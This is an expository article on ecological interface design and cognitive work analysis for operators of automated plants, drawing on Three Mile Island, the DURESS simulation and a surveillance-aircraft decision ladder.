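# Ecological interface design and work domain analysis for supervising automation

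## Why operators need help with events nobody foresaw

Ecological interface design (EID) is a method of designing displays for people who oversee complex, largely automated systems such as power stations, refineries and aircraft. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente set it out around 1990. The designer first models the purposes, physical laws and equipment that constrain the system, then shows those constraints on a screen so that operators can see when one is broken. The method came out of research on nuclear safety, and it is mainly meant to help operators when something goes wrong that neither they nor the plant's designers expected and that no procedure covers. This may eventually happen at any automated plant.

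### Supervising an automated plant

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at their set values, and safety systems shut machinery down when a reading crosses a limit. The operator chooses the set values, starts and stops equipment, checks that the automation works, and takes over when it fails. Operators do very little of the fast work. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Within two seconds the safety system had shut down the turbine. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the reactor and ended the chain reaction, and at thirteen seconds the operators switched on a pump.

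Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, pointed out that automating routine tasks creates work, because somebody has to supervise and check the automation. He added that no designer can foresee every condition a plant will meet, so safety sometimes depends on a person who can assess the situation and improvise.

The control rooms of that period gave operators what O'Hara, Higgins and Kramer call "one sensor - one indicator" displays. Each instrument fed its own dial, lamp or chart recorder. A gauge showed the level in a tank, but the operator had to work out whether that level agreed with the flows in and out. Alarms were also tied to individual readings, so a fault that disturbed many readings set off many alarms. At Three Mile Island about a hundred sounded within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, later testified that he would "have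 liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

An experienced operator could take in the pattern of a row of meters on such a panel at a glance, as Rasmussen noted, or read any one of them closely. When computer screens arrived, designers often moved the same readings onto a mimic display, a diagram of the plant's pipes, valves and vessels with a value beside each component. The diagram helps an operator find a reading but does not show how the readings should relate to one another.

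### Three classes of event

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, sort events by how new they are, first to the operators and then to the designers:

- Familiar events come up routinely, and operators have the practice to deal with them.
- Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them. Designers have thought about them, though, and have supplied a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic response.
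- Unfamiliar and unanticipated events are also rare, and the designers missed them. The operators have to devise a response on the spot.

Vicente and Rasmussen say engineers agree that it is not feasible to anticipate every event at the design stage. They cite in support the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), the US nuclear regulator's review of the accident. Designers check a reactor against a set of "design basis" events, which is not meant to list everything that can happen. Each event represents a class of accidents that they judge likely and severe enough to analyse.

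In much of the display work that followed Three Mile Island, designers picked a set of anticipated events, worked out what an operator would need to diagnose each one, and put that information in the control room. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, this procedure "cannot, by definition, cope with unanticipated events". That is slightly too strong, because a panel designed for fifty foreseen faults may happen to contain what an operator needs for another. But this would be luck, and the procedure gives designers no way to check whether the panel will be adequate for faults they didn't foresee.

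Better-arranged controls are not enough to help operators handle unanticipated events either. In routine work people mostly commit slips, in which they intend the right action but carry out another, such as turning the neighbouring switch. Clear labels and sensible spacing reduce these. In an unanticipated event people are more prone to mistakes, in which they do what they intended but the intention was wrong.

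### The water level at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. Water circulated through the core in a closed loop at about 2,155 pounds per square inch, which kept it liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) compares the arrangement to a pressure cooker. A tank connected to the loop, called the pressurizer, held roughly 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Heating or cooling the water in this tank changed the steam pressure, which changed the pressure of the whole loop.

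Operators learned to watch the pressurizer's water level as a sign of how much water the reactor had. In normal running that was sound. The pressurizer was the only part of the system with a steam space; everywhere else liquid filled the pipes. Extra water had nowhere to go except up into the pressurizer, and any loss drew its level down. A simplified equation shows what the cue depended on. Let V be the volume of the loop outside the pressurizer, S the volume of any steam in that loop, A the cross-section of the pressurizer and L its water level. If one gives all the water a single density ρ and neglects the small mass of the steam, the mass of water in the system is

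M = ρ(V − S + A·L)

While the loop contains no steam (S = 0), the mass of water in the system, M, and the pressurizer level, L, rise and fall together. Once steam forms, the change in mass is ρ(A·ΔL − ΔS), where ρ is the density of water, A is the pressurizer's cross-sectional area, and S is the volume of steam in the loop. The level can therefore rise while the system loses water, if the volume of steam in the loop grows by more than the volume of water in the pressurizer.

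A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let off pressure, as designed, and then stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A lamp on the panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the valve's electric power was off. Pressure in the loop fell, but the pressurizer level rose, at first because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped through the valve, and then because the coolant warmed and expanded. About five minutes in, the pressure had dropped so far that the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, raising the level further.

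The operators concluded that the system held plenty of water, perhaps too much. They had learned in training to avoid "going solid", a state in which water fills even the pressurizer and pressure becomes hard to control. Two emergency pumps had started automatically at around two minutes and were injecting about 1,000 gallons a minute. An operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the loop. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the system could hold, and before seven o'clock as much as two thirds of the core was uncovered.

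Vicente and Rasmussen write that the operators believed the pressurizer was full of water when it was mainly full of steam, but in the recorded sequence, the steam was in the reactor and had displaced water into the pressurizer. They are still right that the crew relied on a cue without knowing the conditions under which it held, an error that Rasmussen classed as a procedural trap.

When George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at a quarter to five, separate instruments on the panel showed that the pressurizer level was high and the pressure was low. He had never seen that combination; level and pressure had, he testified, "always performed consistently". The operators had readings of pressure and temperature, which together determine whether water boils. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the interface should have shown them directly that the loop had reached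 boiling conditions, instead of leaving them to infer its state from a level gauge.

The accident only partly fits the label "unanticipated". Derivan's *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes an event that began almost identically at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977, when Derivan was the shift supervisor. The plant lost feedwater, and then a relief valve stayed open. Engineers had analysed small leaks of this general kind before 1979. Three Mile Island even had an emergency procedure under which a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve indicated that the valve was open. The crew saw readings of about 230°F but discounted them because a small leak usually kept the pipe hot. They had never met this combination of events, in the plant or in the simulator.

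The case also supports remedies other than a new display. Better training would have helped, and so would leaving the emergency pumps alone, since the automatic response was right. Those remedies work for this accident because everyone now knows what happened. The argument for EID concerns future accidents that nobody has foreseen. A single well-documented disaster is weak evidence for that argument, but Rasmussen had been collecting other cases for a decade.

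### From equipment to operators at Risø

Risø National Laboratory was Denmark's centre for research on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Rasmussen joined it in 1956 and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987. The department's early reliability studies dealt with hardware, with a 1962 report on reactor instruments with redundant channels and a 1963 report on failures of electronic equipment. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* (Kant, 2016) explains how this work led to research on operators. A designer may be unable to account for every combination of rare faults, and spare equipment for each very rare one may cost too much. A person can adapt to such a fault but is also hard to predict. Kant quotes the complaint in *Notes on Human Factors Problems in Process Plant Reliability and Safety Prediction* (Rasmussen and Taylor, 1976) that "the human element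 is the imp of the system".

For the 1969 paper, Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious nuclear accidents and incidents reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen occurred at reactors, nine in chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in "hot cells", the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive sources. Most began during non-routine work such as start-up, experiments or maintenance. Human actions triggered roughly three quarters of them, but only three resulted from a simple accidental operation, presumably because designers had already guarded against those. He judged that in nearly all the cases, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the state of the plant.

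Reactors shut themselves down after many kinds of error, which might have skewed the sample. So Rasmussen also reviewed about a hundred air accidents, since aircraft have no automatic shut-down to protect the pilot. Simple errors again played a small part. Most failures happened in complex, non-routine situations where the pilot had to weigh many variables at once, typically when landing in bad weather with some information outside the window and some on the instruments.

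Rasmussen named the main limits of this evidence: the cases were few and complicated, and the findings rested on subjective judgement. Accident files also leave out the strange events that operators handled well. The review emphasises the operator's difficulty in identifying the plant's condition during non-routine work, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen later summarise it as having traced the errors to situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. In about a third of the nuclear cases, people had departed from a prescribed procedure, which means that somebody had foreseen the danger. The review is therefore good evidence that operators need help recognising abnormal states, but weaker evidence of how many of those states no designer had foreseen.

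In it, Rasmussen reported that reactor operators tended to distrust readings that pointed to a rare but dangerous condition, much as happened later with the hot pipe at Three Mile Island. He compared them to the astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 noticed that a star had moved between two nights' observations, assumed an error, and so failed to discover Neptune. Lalande's inference was reasonable because errors are more common than new planets, so telling operators to be more careful does not help much.

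The research continued through the 1970s. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) describes trials of a prototype digital console at a research reactor, field studies of electronics technicians and power-plant operators, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human error. In 1974 Rasmussen published an engineering analysis of what controlling unanticipated events requires. Vicente spent a year at the laboratory as a visiting scientist in 1987–88, and he and Rasmussen issued a first report on ecological interface design there in 1988.

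### Constraints, and what a controller must contain

The 1974 analysis started from how a plant behaves when it works. Designers know a good deal about this because they built the plant to behave that way, but they cannot list every way it may fail.

The work domain is the system under control, described apart from any particular task, user or event. A reactor's work domain includes the core, the loop and the pumps, the physics of heat and water, and the purposes of producing power and containing radioactivity. It leaves out the start-up procedure and the habits of the night shift. A constraint is a relation that must hold while the system works properly. Constraints come from physical law, the system's purposes, equipment limits, layout, and legal and company policy.

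If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 7 flow out, conservation of mass requires the tank to gain 3 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, the cause may be a cracked seam, an open drain or a faulty flow meter, but the mismatch appears whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Vicente and Rasmussen base their argument on this point. A fault changes how the system works, so it breaks at least one of the constraints that held before, and detecting the fault means detecting the broken constraint. An operator can do that only with readings of every variable in the constraint. Without the outflow reading, a gain of 1 litre a minute would look normal. Since nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to represent all those that matter to the system's goals.

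The argument depends on the designers' knowledge, because they can draw only the constraints they know about. Sensors are also noisy, so small mismatches appear even in a healthy plant. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that an operator may overlook or misread a broken constraint even when the display shows it clearly. A computer could check for mismatches instead. Control engineers had already built systems that compare a plant with a mathematical model of it and treat any unexplained difference as a sign of a fault. EID gives operators the information to make that comparison and leaves them to detect, diagnose and correct the fault.

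This argument rests on two premises from control theory. One is that a complex system needs a complex controller, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the Law of Requisite Variety. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off can warm a room on a cold day but can't cool it on a hot one. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that simplifying a control panel does not remove the plant's complexity, which the designer, the machine or the operator still has to handle.

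The other premise is that a good controller must be, or must contain, a model of what it controls. People can use such a model without being able to describe it. For example, a person steering a boat who starts to straighten the rudder before the bow has come round is acting on a model of how the boat turns. When the model is wrong, the control is wrong too. The crew at Three Mile Island acted consistently on a model in which the pressurizer level indicated how much water was in the system. Designers can build an adequate model for foreseen events into the automation and procedures. For unforeseen events, the operator needs a model that still holds when the plant is in an unusual state, and EID puts that model on the display.

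According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the designer must then decide how to describe the constraints of a work domain and how to present them in the form people can best take in. This pairing of environment and person is part of the reason they named the approach after ecological psychology, which studies organisms and their surroundings as a single system.

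## The abstraction hierarchy: describing a system by its purposes and its parts

Work domain analysis models the constraints of a work domain. Designers usually do it with an abstraction hierarchy, which Rasmussen first published in a Risø technical report in 1979. An abstraction hierarchy describes one system at several levels, each in its own terms, from the system's purposes at the top to the position and appearance of its equipment at the bottom. A heating engineer could describe a domestic boiler as a way to keep a family warm, a balance between energy coming in and going out, a heating process, a burner with a pump and pipes, or a white box on the kitchen wall.

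### Five levels, joined by why and how

Vicente and Rasmussen list five levels that have proved useful for process plants:

- Functional purpose: what the plant is for.
- Abstract function: the flows of mass, energy, information or value that serve the purpose, and the laws that govern them.
- Generalized function: ordinary processes such as heating, pumping and storage, whatever machine does them.
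- Physical function: the machines, with their settings, capacities and connections.
- Physical form: where the machines are and what they look like.

Means-ends links join each level to its neighbours. For a generalized function such as "heat the water", the level above contains the reason, which is to replace the energy that leaves with the outflow, and the level below contains the means, an electric heater. For the heater, "heat the water" is the reason. An item can have several reasons and several means. For example, one pump may both supply water and cool a machine, and two pumps may do the same job.

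These links work in both directions. The plant's purposes determine which valve settings are correct, and those settings determine whether the plant achieves its purposes.

A designer can also divide a system into parts. A power station contains a cooling system, which contains a pump, which contains a bearing. This part-whole axis is separate from the means-ends axis, since everything from the station to the bearing has a purpose, a process and a physical form. Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, proposed that computers should combine plant measurements along both axes to help operators during disturbances. People easily confuse the axes because moving up either one removes detail. Moving up from the pump on the part-whole axis leads to the cooling system that contains it, while moving up on the means-ends axis leads to the reason for having the pump, which is to remove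 heat.

### DURESS, level by level

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, work through the method on DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant for experiments. Two streams of cold water, A and B, feed two reservoirs. Each stream has a pump and a main valve, then splits between two more valves, one for each reservoir, so either stream can supply either reservoir. Each reservoir has its own heater. People outside the plant set the demand for water from each reservoir and can change it. The operator controls six valves, two pumps and two heaters. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente, in *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, used a later version, DURESS II, in which the operator also controls the two outlet valves.

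At the level of functional purpose, the plant has four goals. Reservoir 1 should stay at 40 °C and reservoir 2 at 20 °C, and each should hold enough water to meet its demand, D1 or D2. The operator should meet these goals without letting water boil or spill and without heating an empty reservoir, which would damage it.

At the level of abstract function, each reservoir is a store of mass and a store of energy. Let V be the volume of water, ρ its density, and W_in and W_out the mass flowing in and out each second. Conservation of mass gives

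ρ · dV/dt = W_in − W_out

Energy enters with the incoming water and from the heater, and leaves with the outgoing water. Let E be the stored energy (counted from water at 0 °C), c the specific heat of water, Q the heater's power, T_in the temperature of the incoming water and T the temperature of the reservoir. If the water is well mixed and no heat escapes through the walls,

dE/dt = c · W_in · T_in + Q − c · W_out · T

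Temperature depends on both stores, because it measures energy per unit of mass:

T = E / (ρ · c · V)

Combining the three equations gives the rate at which the temperature changes:

ρ · c · V · dT/dt = Q − c · W_in · (T − T_in)

Outflow does not directly change the reservoir's temperature, because the water that leaves is as warm as the water that stays. Cold inflow lowers the temperature and the heater raises it, and both act more slowly when the reservoir is fuller.

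These equations also show how much power each heater needs. In a steady state the temperature does not change and the inflow equals the demand, D, so

Q / D = c · (T − T_in)

The answer depends on the inlet temperature. One participant in Hajdukiewicz and Vicente's experiments wrote instructions for running the plant that used a difference of 30 degrees between reservoir 1 and the incoming water, and 10 degrees for reservoir 2. The incoming water is therefore at 10 °C. Reservoir 1 needs 30c of heater power per unit of flow and reservoir 2 needs 10c, or about 125 and 42 kilowatts for each kilogram per second, which accounts for the threefold difference. On the scales of DURESS II, the rule is to set the first heater to D1 and the second to a third of D2. With an inlet at 0 °C the ratio would be two, and at 15 °C it would be five, so an operator who has memorised "three to one" has a rule that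 works only for this inlet temperature and these two goals.

The level of generalized function contains the processes that produce the balances: supplying, storing and removing water and heat. The incoming water, at 10 °C, is a source of energy in the balance, but it also cools the reservoir because it carries less energy per kilogram than the water already there. The measurements at this level are the flow through each pipe and the rate at which each heater delivers heat.

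Physical function covers the valves, pumps and heaters and their settings. In DURESS II, the time constant is normally 15 seconds for the heaters and 5 seconds for the other components, so a flow may briefly differ from its valve setting when nothing is wrong. Physical form is the layout of this equipment. Layout matters little in a simulation, but it matters more in a real plant, where a leaking pipe may drip on whatever is beneath it.

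Vicente and Rasmussen draw the links between the levels and find three reasons an action can have unwanted side effects. Temperature depends on volume by definition, and no redesign can change that. Each stream of water supplies both mass and energy, though separate equipment could supply them independently. Finally, because the reservoirs share the streams, an operator who adjusts a stream to fill one reservoir may leave the other with too little water. Giving each reservoir its own stream would prevent this, but then a blocked pump would cut off a reservoir completely. With shared streams, the operator can supply both from the pump that still works.

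The links also suggest that it is easier to settle the water before the temperature, because changing the flow of water disturbs the temperature, but changing the heater doesn't affect the volume. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak in which most people who ran a similar plant had discovered this strategy after 12 trials.

### Why not a parts list or a list of tasks?

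Other diagrams are also hierarchies, but their links mean something else. In an organisation chart, a link shows authority, such as a shift supervisor's authority to direct an operator. A work domain model includes neither the supervisor nor the operator.

In a parts list, a link means that one thing contains another. Suppose reservoir 1 is too cold. The entry for reservoir 1 lists a tank and a heater, but not the pump in stream B, which may be sending in too much cold water. Means-ends links from the temperature goal lead to the tank, the heater and both streams. Vicente and Rasmussen make this objection to part-whole and classification hierarchies in general. Such hierarchies help people narrow a search, but the components under a heading may not be the ones that serve the goal.

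A task breakdown divides a job into a sequence of actions, such as opening the main valve, starting the pump, opening the valve to reservoir 1 and turning on the heater. A display designed around one sequence makes that sequence easy but may make others harder. If pump A is blocked, the operator needs to know that stream B can do the same work, and that information is in the abstraction hierarchy but not in the sequence. However, the hierarchy contains every means of filling the reservoir but no advice about what to do first, so a novice starting the plant would be better off with the list of actions.

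### Finding a leak

A leak in DURESS shows how a broken constraint reveals a fault, and how the trouble spreads across the levels.

Suppose reservoir 1 holds 60 litres at 40 °C. It takes in 6 litres a minute, delivers 6, and needs about 12.5 kilowatts from its heater. Then a seam splits and leaks 2 litres a minute. For the next half hour the plant still achieves its purposes. Users get their 6 litres a minute, and the temperature stays at 40 °C because the escaping water is as warm as the rest. All the equipment is set correctly. But the mass balance is wrong by 2 litres a minute. The measured inflow and outflow are equal, so the volume should be constant, yet after five minutes it has fallen to 50 litres.

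To see this, the operator needs all three measurements. If the display omits the outflow, the falling volume could mean that the users are drawing 8 litres a minute. If it omits the inflow, the falling volume could mean that only 4 litres a minute are coming in. If it omits the volume, the operator sees 6 litres a minute coming in and 6 going out, and nothing looks wrong. In each case the operator has one equation with one unknown, and some value of the unknown will always satisfy it.

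An operator who raises the inflow to 8 litres a minute will stop the volume from falling. But if the heater stays as it was, the extra cold water will bring the temperature down towards 32.5 °C, so the leak now affects the temperature goal. Vicente and Rasmussen describe the same upward path, in which a leak disturbs the storage of water and heat, then the amounts of mass and energy, and eventually the plant's purposes.

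Other faults appear at different levels of the hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a blocked valve, which is set to open but has no flow through it. The mismatch between its setting (physical function) and its flow (generalized function) directly identifies the faulty component.

When a problem first appears at the top of the hierarchy, the operator can follow the links down. If the temperature of reservoir 1 changes unexpectedly, either the volume or the stored energy must have changed. If the volume is steady, the operator can ignore the mass balance and check whether energy is entering or leaving at the wrong rate. If too little energy is entering, the problem is with the incoming water or the heater.

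A leak is a "broken constraint" in the sense that water goes somewhere the designers' description does not allow for, but mass is still conserved. Because conservation of mass always holds, a lasting mismatch must mean that something in the plant or its instruments differs from that description, which makes the method stronger.

The designers' limited knowledge remains a problem, and a serious one for systems whose constraints nobody has worked out. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a person tying shoes by remote control, using dials that show the positions of the laces. If a lace snaps, its tension would be useful to know, but nobody thought to provide a dial for it. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that physical laws and the available equipment still limit what anyone can do about a fault, and the hierarchy includes both. This helps an operator keep control of the plant, but it is less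 helpful for explaining what has happened to it.

### Do experts reason from purposes to parts?

Vicente and Rasmussen also claim that skilled people already solve problems by starting from a purpose and working down to the parts. This would make their search efficient. Someone repairing a television can first find the function that has failed, such as the power supply, and then examine only the components that serve it. Suppose each function depends on three items at the next level, and there are four steps down. The television then has 81 components, but a repairer who can identify the faulty branch at each step needs at most 12 checks. The reduction is smaller in a plant like DURESS, where different branches share components.

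Much of the evidence consists of verbal protocols, which are records of what people say as they think aloud. The psychologist Karl Duncker collected them from people solving practical problems, and Adriaan de Groot from world-class chess players. Rasmussen studied professional technicians looking for faults in real equipment, Itoh and colleagues studied nuclear plant operators, and others studied expert programmers. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the reasoning in all of these studies fits an abstraction hierarchy, and in virtually every one people began at a high level and narrowed their attention to details.

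Duncker's and de Groot's transcripts are a fairly weak test of the abstraction hierarchy. Someone looking for movement between levels can probably find it in many transcripts, and Duncker and de Groot gathered theirs long before Rasmussen published the hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen don't report comparing it with another scheme that might have fitted the same transcripts as well or better. They are more careful about a larger body of research in which experts seem to organise their knowledge in a "functional hierarchy". Those studies rarely define the term, and Vicente and Rasmussen warn that treating them as support for the abstraction hierarchy would go "well beyond the data".

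Much of the case for EID does not depend on this claim. Operators need the inflow, outflow and volume to detect a leak, however they reason. If experts do not think from purposes to parts, designers have less reason to organise a display by levels, but no less reason to include these variables.

### Would two analysts build the same model?

Vicente and Rasmussen hold that designers should judge the content of a display by analysis and use experiments only to decide its form. If two analysts modelled the same plant differently, their operators would get different information, and on this view no experiment would settle which model was right.

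The available comparisons are mildly reassuring. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compares models of two similar naval combat vessels and finds them alike in scope and content. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*, found similar content and types of item in independently developed models of two command-and-control environments. But each comparison involves only two models, and the systems were similar but not identical, so a difference could come from the system or the analyst. Giving several analysts the same plant and documents would be more informative.

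The distinctions between levels are open to dispute. In DURESS, the water entering reservoir 1 appears under abstract function as a source of mass and under generalized function as the flows through two valves. These entries differ only in that the first adds the two flows together. The hierarchy also describes objects, such as pumps, at its lower levels and relations between variables at its upper ones. *Model-Based Integration and Interpretation of Data* (Petersen, 2004) proposed a three-layer model to clarify how Rasmussen's hierarchy combines the two.

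The method's founders described it in different ways. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, in *Work Domain Analysis*, discuss the differences between a 1994 book by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein and a 1999 book by Vicente, then propose their own procedure, using a family home as the worked example. Detailed worked examples were scarce for a long time. *Making the abstraction hierarchy concrete* (1994) supplied some, but *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* still reported that there were very few, and that building a thorough hierarchy for a complex system is a large task.

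For a display, ambiguity about which level an item belongs to probably matters less than leaving the item out, because the operator can use the inflow reading whichever level the analyst assigned it to. The ambiguity matters more if a computer has to reason with the model, and on this point the Danish engineer Morten Lind, Rasmussen's co-author in 1981, departed from Rasmussen's approach.

In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), Lind uses examples from power plants to argue that the levels and the relations between them are too vague. He also wants analysts to give up a fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify the levels of each system. Vicente and Rasmussen had already written in 1992 that the number and content of the levels would vary between domains, so their view is close to Lind's on that point. But saying that the levels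 can vary doesn't explain how to identify them, so that part of Lind's criticism stands.

Lind's alternative, multilevel flow modelling, dates from the early 1980s. *Multilevel Flow Modelling of Process Plant for Diagnosis and Control* represents a plant by its flows of mass and energy at several levels of abstraction, using a pressurized water reactor as the example. The method keeps the means-ends and part-whole axes but limits the modeller to objectives, flow structures, a set of standard functions, and specified relations between them. For the water in reservoir 1 of DURESS, a modeller would draw a source, a transport function for the inlet, a storage function for the tank, a second transport function for the outlet, and a sink for the users. The modeller would then link the objective of meeting the demand to this structure.

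Because every symbol has a fixed meaning, a program can follow the relations from one function to the next. It can infer, for example, that if the inlet delivers too little, the tank will run low, the outlet will deliver too little, and the plant will fail to meet its demand. Zhang, Lind and Ravn, in *Consequence Reasoning in Multilevel Flow Modelling*, show how to use the models to work out the consequences of a disturbance. A program cannot do this with an abstraction hierarchy drawn as boxes and lines unless someone adds the equations, as Vicente and Rasmussen did for DURESS.

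Multilevel flow modelling is therefore more rigorous as a language, but it doesn't ensure that two analysts would build the same model. Lind (2017) concedes that its concepts, syntax and reasoning algorithms are highly sophisticated, but the process of building a model is not. In his 2003 criticism, Lind also acknowledged that any attempt to define the hierarchy's terms more exactly will reduce the range of work domains it fits. A language of mass and energy flows suits a reactor or a refinery, but is much less useful in the command-and-control environments that Burns and colleagues compared, where the important constraints are not balances of water and heat.

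## Cognitive work analysis and its five phases

Cognitive work analysis has five phases. The first, work domain analysis, describes the plant but not the people who run it. Designers also need to know what operators have to do, how they could do it, how they might share the work and what skills it takes, and the other four phases cover these questions. The concepts and diagrams come from Rasmussen's group at Risø, and Vicente's 1999 book gave the phases the names that most analysts now use.

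### Directions, habits and maps

Vicente sorted methods of studying work into three kinds, using a distinction that Rasmussen had drawn two years earlier. Normative analysis sets out how people should work, descriptive analysis records how they actually work, and formative analysis identifies how they could work within the constraints.

Suppose someone wants to help drivers get from a town's railway station to its hospital. The normative approach is to write directions: left at the church, second right, over the bridge. Directions are quick to follow and suit a stranger, but they describe only one route, so they don't help a driver find another way if the bridge is closed.

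The descriptive approach is to follow local drivers for a month. This would reveal shortcuts the writer of the directions didn't know about, and might show that drivers avoid the school in the afternoon. It would miss any route that nobody needed that month. Naikar and colleagues make the same point with the example of a house, where an observer may see the family come in by the front door every day and never learn that they climb through a window when they forget their keys.

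The formative approach is like giving a driver a map. The driver can use it to get around a closed bridge, even if nobody expected the closure, but has to plan the route, which takes time and can go wrong. Vicente concluded that some form of task analysis was indispensable, so cognitive work analysis adds one to the map of the work domain.

The case for formative analysis is strongest when the system doesn't exist yet. Elix and Naikar (2008), in *Designing safe and effective future systems*, point out that analysts cannot observe work in such a system. They also cannot list all the correct task sequences, because workers invent new ones as they gain experience and nobody knows what the goals will be in unforeseen situations.

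### A surveillance flight in bad weather

Elix and Naikar's example is a future uninhabited aircraft for patrolling the seas around Australia. The aircraft is flying to a patrol area with bad weather ahead, and its operators are on the ground. Elix and Naikar analysed its control tasks in detail, and the other phases can be sketched for the same flight.

| Phase | What analysts start from | What they produce | What it helps designers decide |
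|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Engineering documents, workplace observation, interviews with experts | An abstraction hierarchy, usually with a part-whole axis | Which variables to measure and display |
| Control task analysis | The work domain model and the situations that recur | A chart of situations and functions, and a decision ladder for each function | What information people need in each situation, and which decisions need an aid |
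| Strategies analysis | The control tasks and the possible ways of doing them | A flow diagram of each strategy | Which ways of working the software should support |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | The earlier models, and criteria for sharing work | Possible divisions of work among people and machines | Crew size, roles, automation and communication links |
| Worker competencies analysis | The demands found so far, and the limits of human perception and reasoning | The skills, rules and knowledge that the work requires | Training, selection and the form of displays |

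The work domain model for this flight would contain the purpose of watching the sea, functions such as navigation and sensing, and the engine, fuel and radio that make them possible. It would include the physical relations between wind, speed and fuel use, but not a particular storm or a plan for dealing with one. A designer could see from the model that the display should relate wind to fuel, because a headwind reduces the aircraft's range.

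It is less obvious whether the model should include the autopilot. Vicente defined a work domain as independent of any automation, and some analysts took this to mean that the model had to exclude control systems. Naikar (2012), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, argues that a model can include the lasting properties of control systems but not their behaviour. On this reading, the model can include the range of speeds the autopilot can hold, but not the turn it makes at ten o'clock.

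In control task analysis, analysts work out what has to be done, but not who does it or how. Elix and Naikar first drew a chart with the stages of a mission along one side, such as "in hangar", "on runway" and "en route". They added the functions the system must perform, including planning the mission, flying and navigating, and identifying targets, and marked the stages in which each function can occur and those in which it typically does. Then they drew a decision ladder for each function.

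### The decision ladder

Rasmussen developed the decision ladder in the 1970s, after asking experienced workers in power stations to think aloud. Naikar (2010) recounts in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* that the workers said very little about how they reached their conclusions and mostly mentioned what they knew or wanted to know about the plant and their tasks. The ladder therefore distinguishes activities, such as observing and predicting, from the states of knowledge that result from them. Its left leg goes up from an alert to an understanding of the situation, the top is for weighing options against goals, and the right leg goes down through planning to action.

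Elix and Naikar write most of the states of knowledge as questions that come up on flight after flight. For the function of flying and navigating, with bad weather ahead, they include:

- Alert: Is there a threat to the aircraft's safety?
- Information: What are the temperature, cloud and wind? What are the aircraft's altitude and speed?
- System state: How is the weather affecting the aircraft's performance? Can it still reach its destination?
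- Options: Is it possible to change the aircraft's speed or heading, its route or its destination?
- Goal: The overall goal is to reach the destination safely and efficiently. Which of the two should come first now?
- Target state, task and procedure: Should the route change? Which route will get the aircraft there? What steps will put it on that route?

Elix and Naikar distinguish questions about information, which need one kind of data, such as data on the weather, from questions about the system state, which need at least two, such as the weather and the aircraft's behaviour. System-state questions therefore show display designers where someone has to combine readings that the display could combine for them.

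A novice, or an expert in an unfamiliar storm, may go through every step of the decision ladder. Experienced people rarely do, because they take shortcuts called shunts and leaps. In a shunt, an activity leads directly to a state of knowledge further along, as when an operator looks at the readings and immediately knows that the aircraft should descend. In a leap, one state of knowledge brings another to mind, as when an operator who knows that ice is forming on the wings knows to descend without comparing options. In a practised movement, the operator goes straight from the first signal to the action. People can also start partway along the ladder and work backwards. If an air traffic controller orders a new route, the operator starts with the task and then checks whether there is enough fuel for it.

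Shortcuts save time, but their reliability depends on the cues that trigger them. In terms of the decision ladder, the crew at Three Mile Island went from observing a high water level to the task of cutting the pumps without establishing the state of the reactor. A designer who has drawn the ladder can see which steps a shortcut skips and make the information those steps would provide easy to check.

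Banks, Plant and Stanton (2020), in *Leaps and shunts*, used the ladder in this way for airliners. They interviewed six airline pilots about an engine oil leak, drew the decisions as a ladder, and derived suggestions for a cockpit decision aid. Such ladders cover situations that analysts can name in advance, such as an oil leak, but the operator still needs the work domain model for unforeseen events.

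### Strategies, crews and skills

Operators can usually do the same control task in several ways. Suppose the aircraft is losing speed and the operator wants to know why. One strategy is to recognise the pattern of readings as icing. Another is to assume that ice is forming, work out what the readings would then be, and compare them with the actual ones. Recognition is quick but depends on having seen icing before. Testing a hypothesis works for unfamiliar faults but takes more time and memory, and according to Naikar, Rasmussen's electronics technicians tended to avoid hypothesis testing for that reason.

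Analysts include strategies that people currently avoid, because better tools might make those strategies practical. On this flight, software could calculate the readings that ice would produce, and the operator could compare them with the actual readings. Operators also switch strategies as their workload changes, so the software should let them switch partway through a problem.

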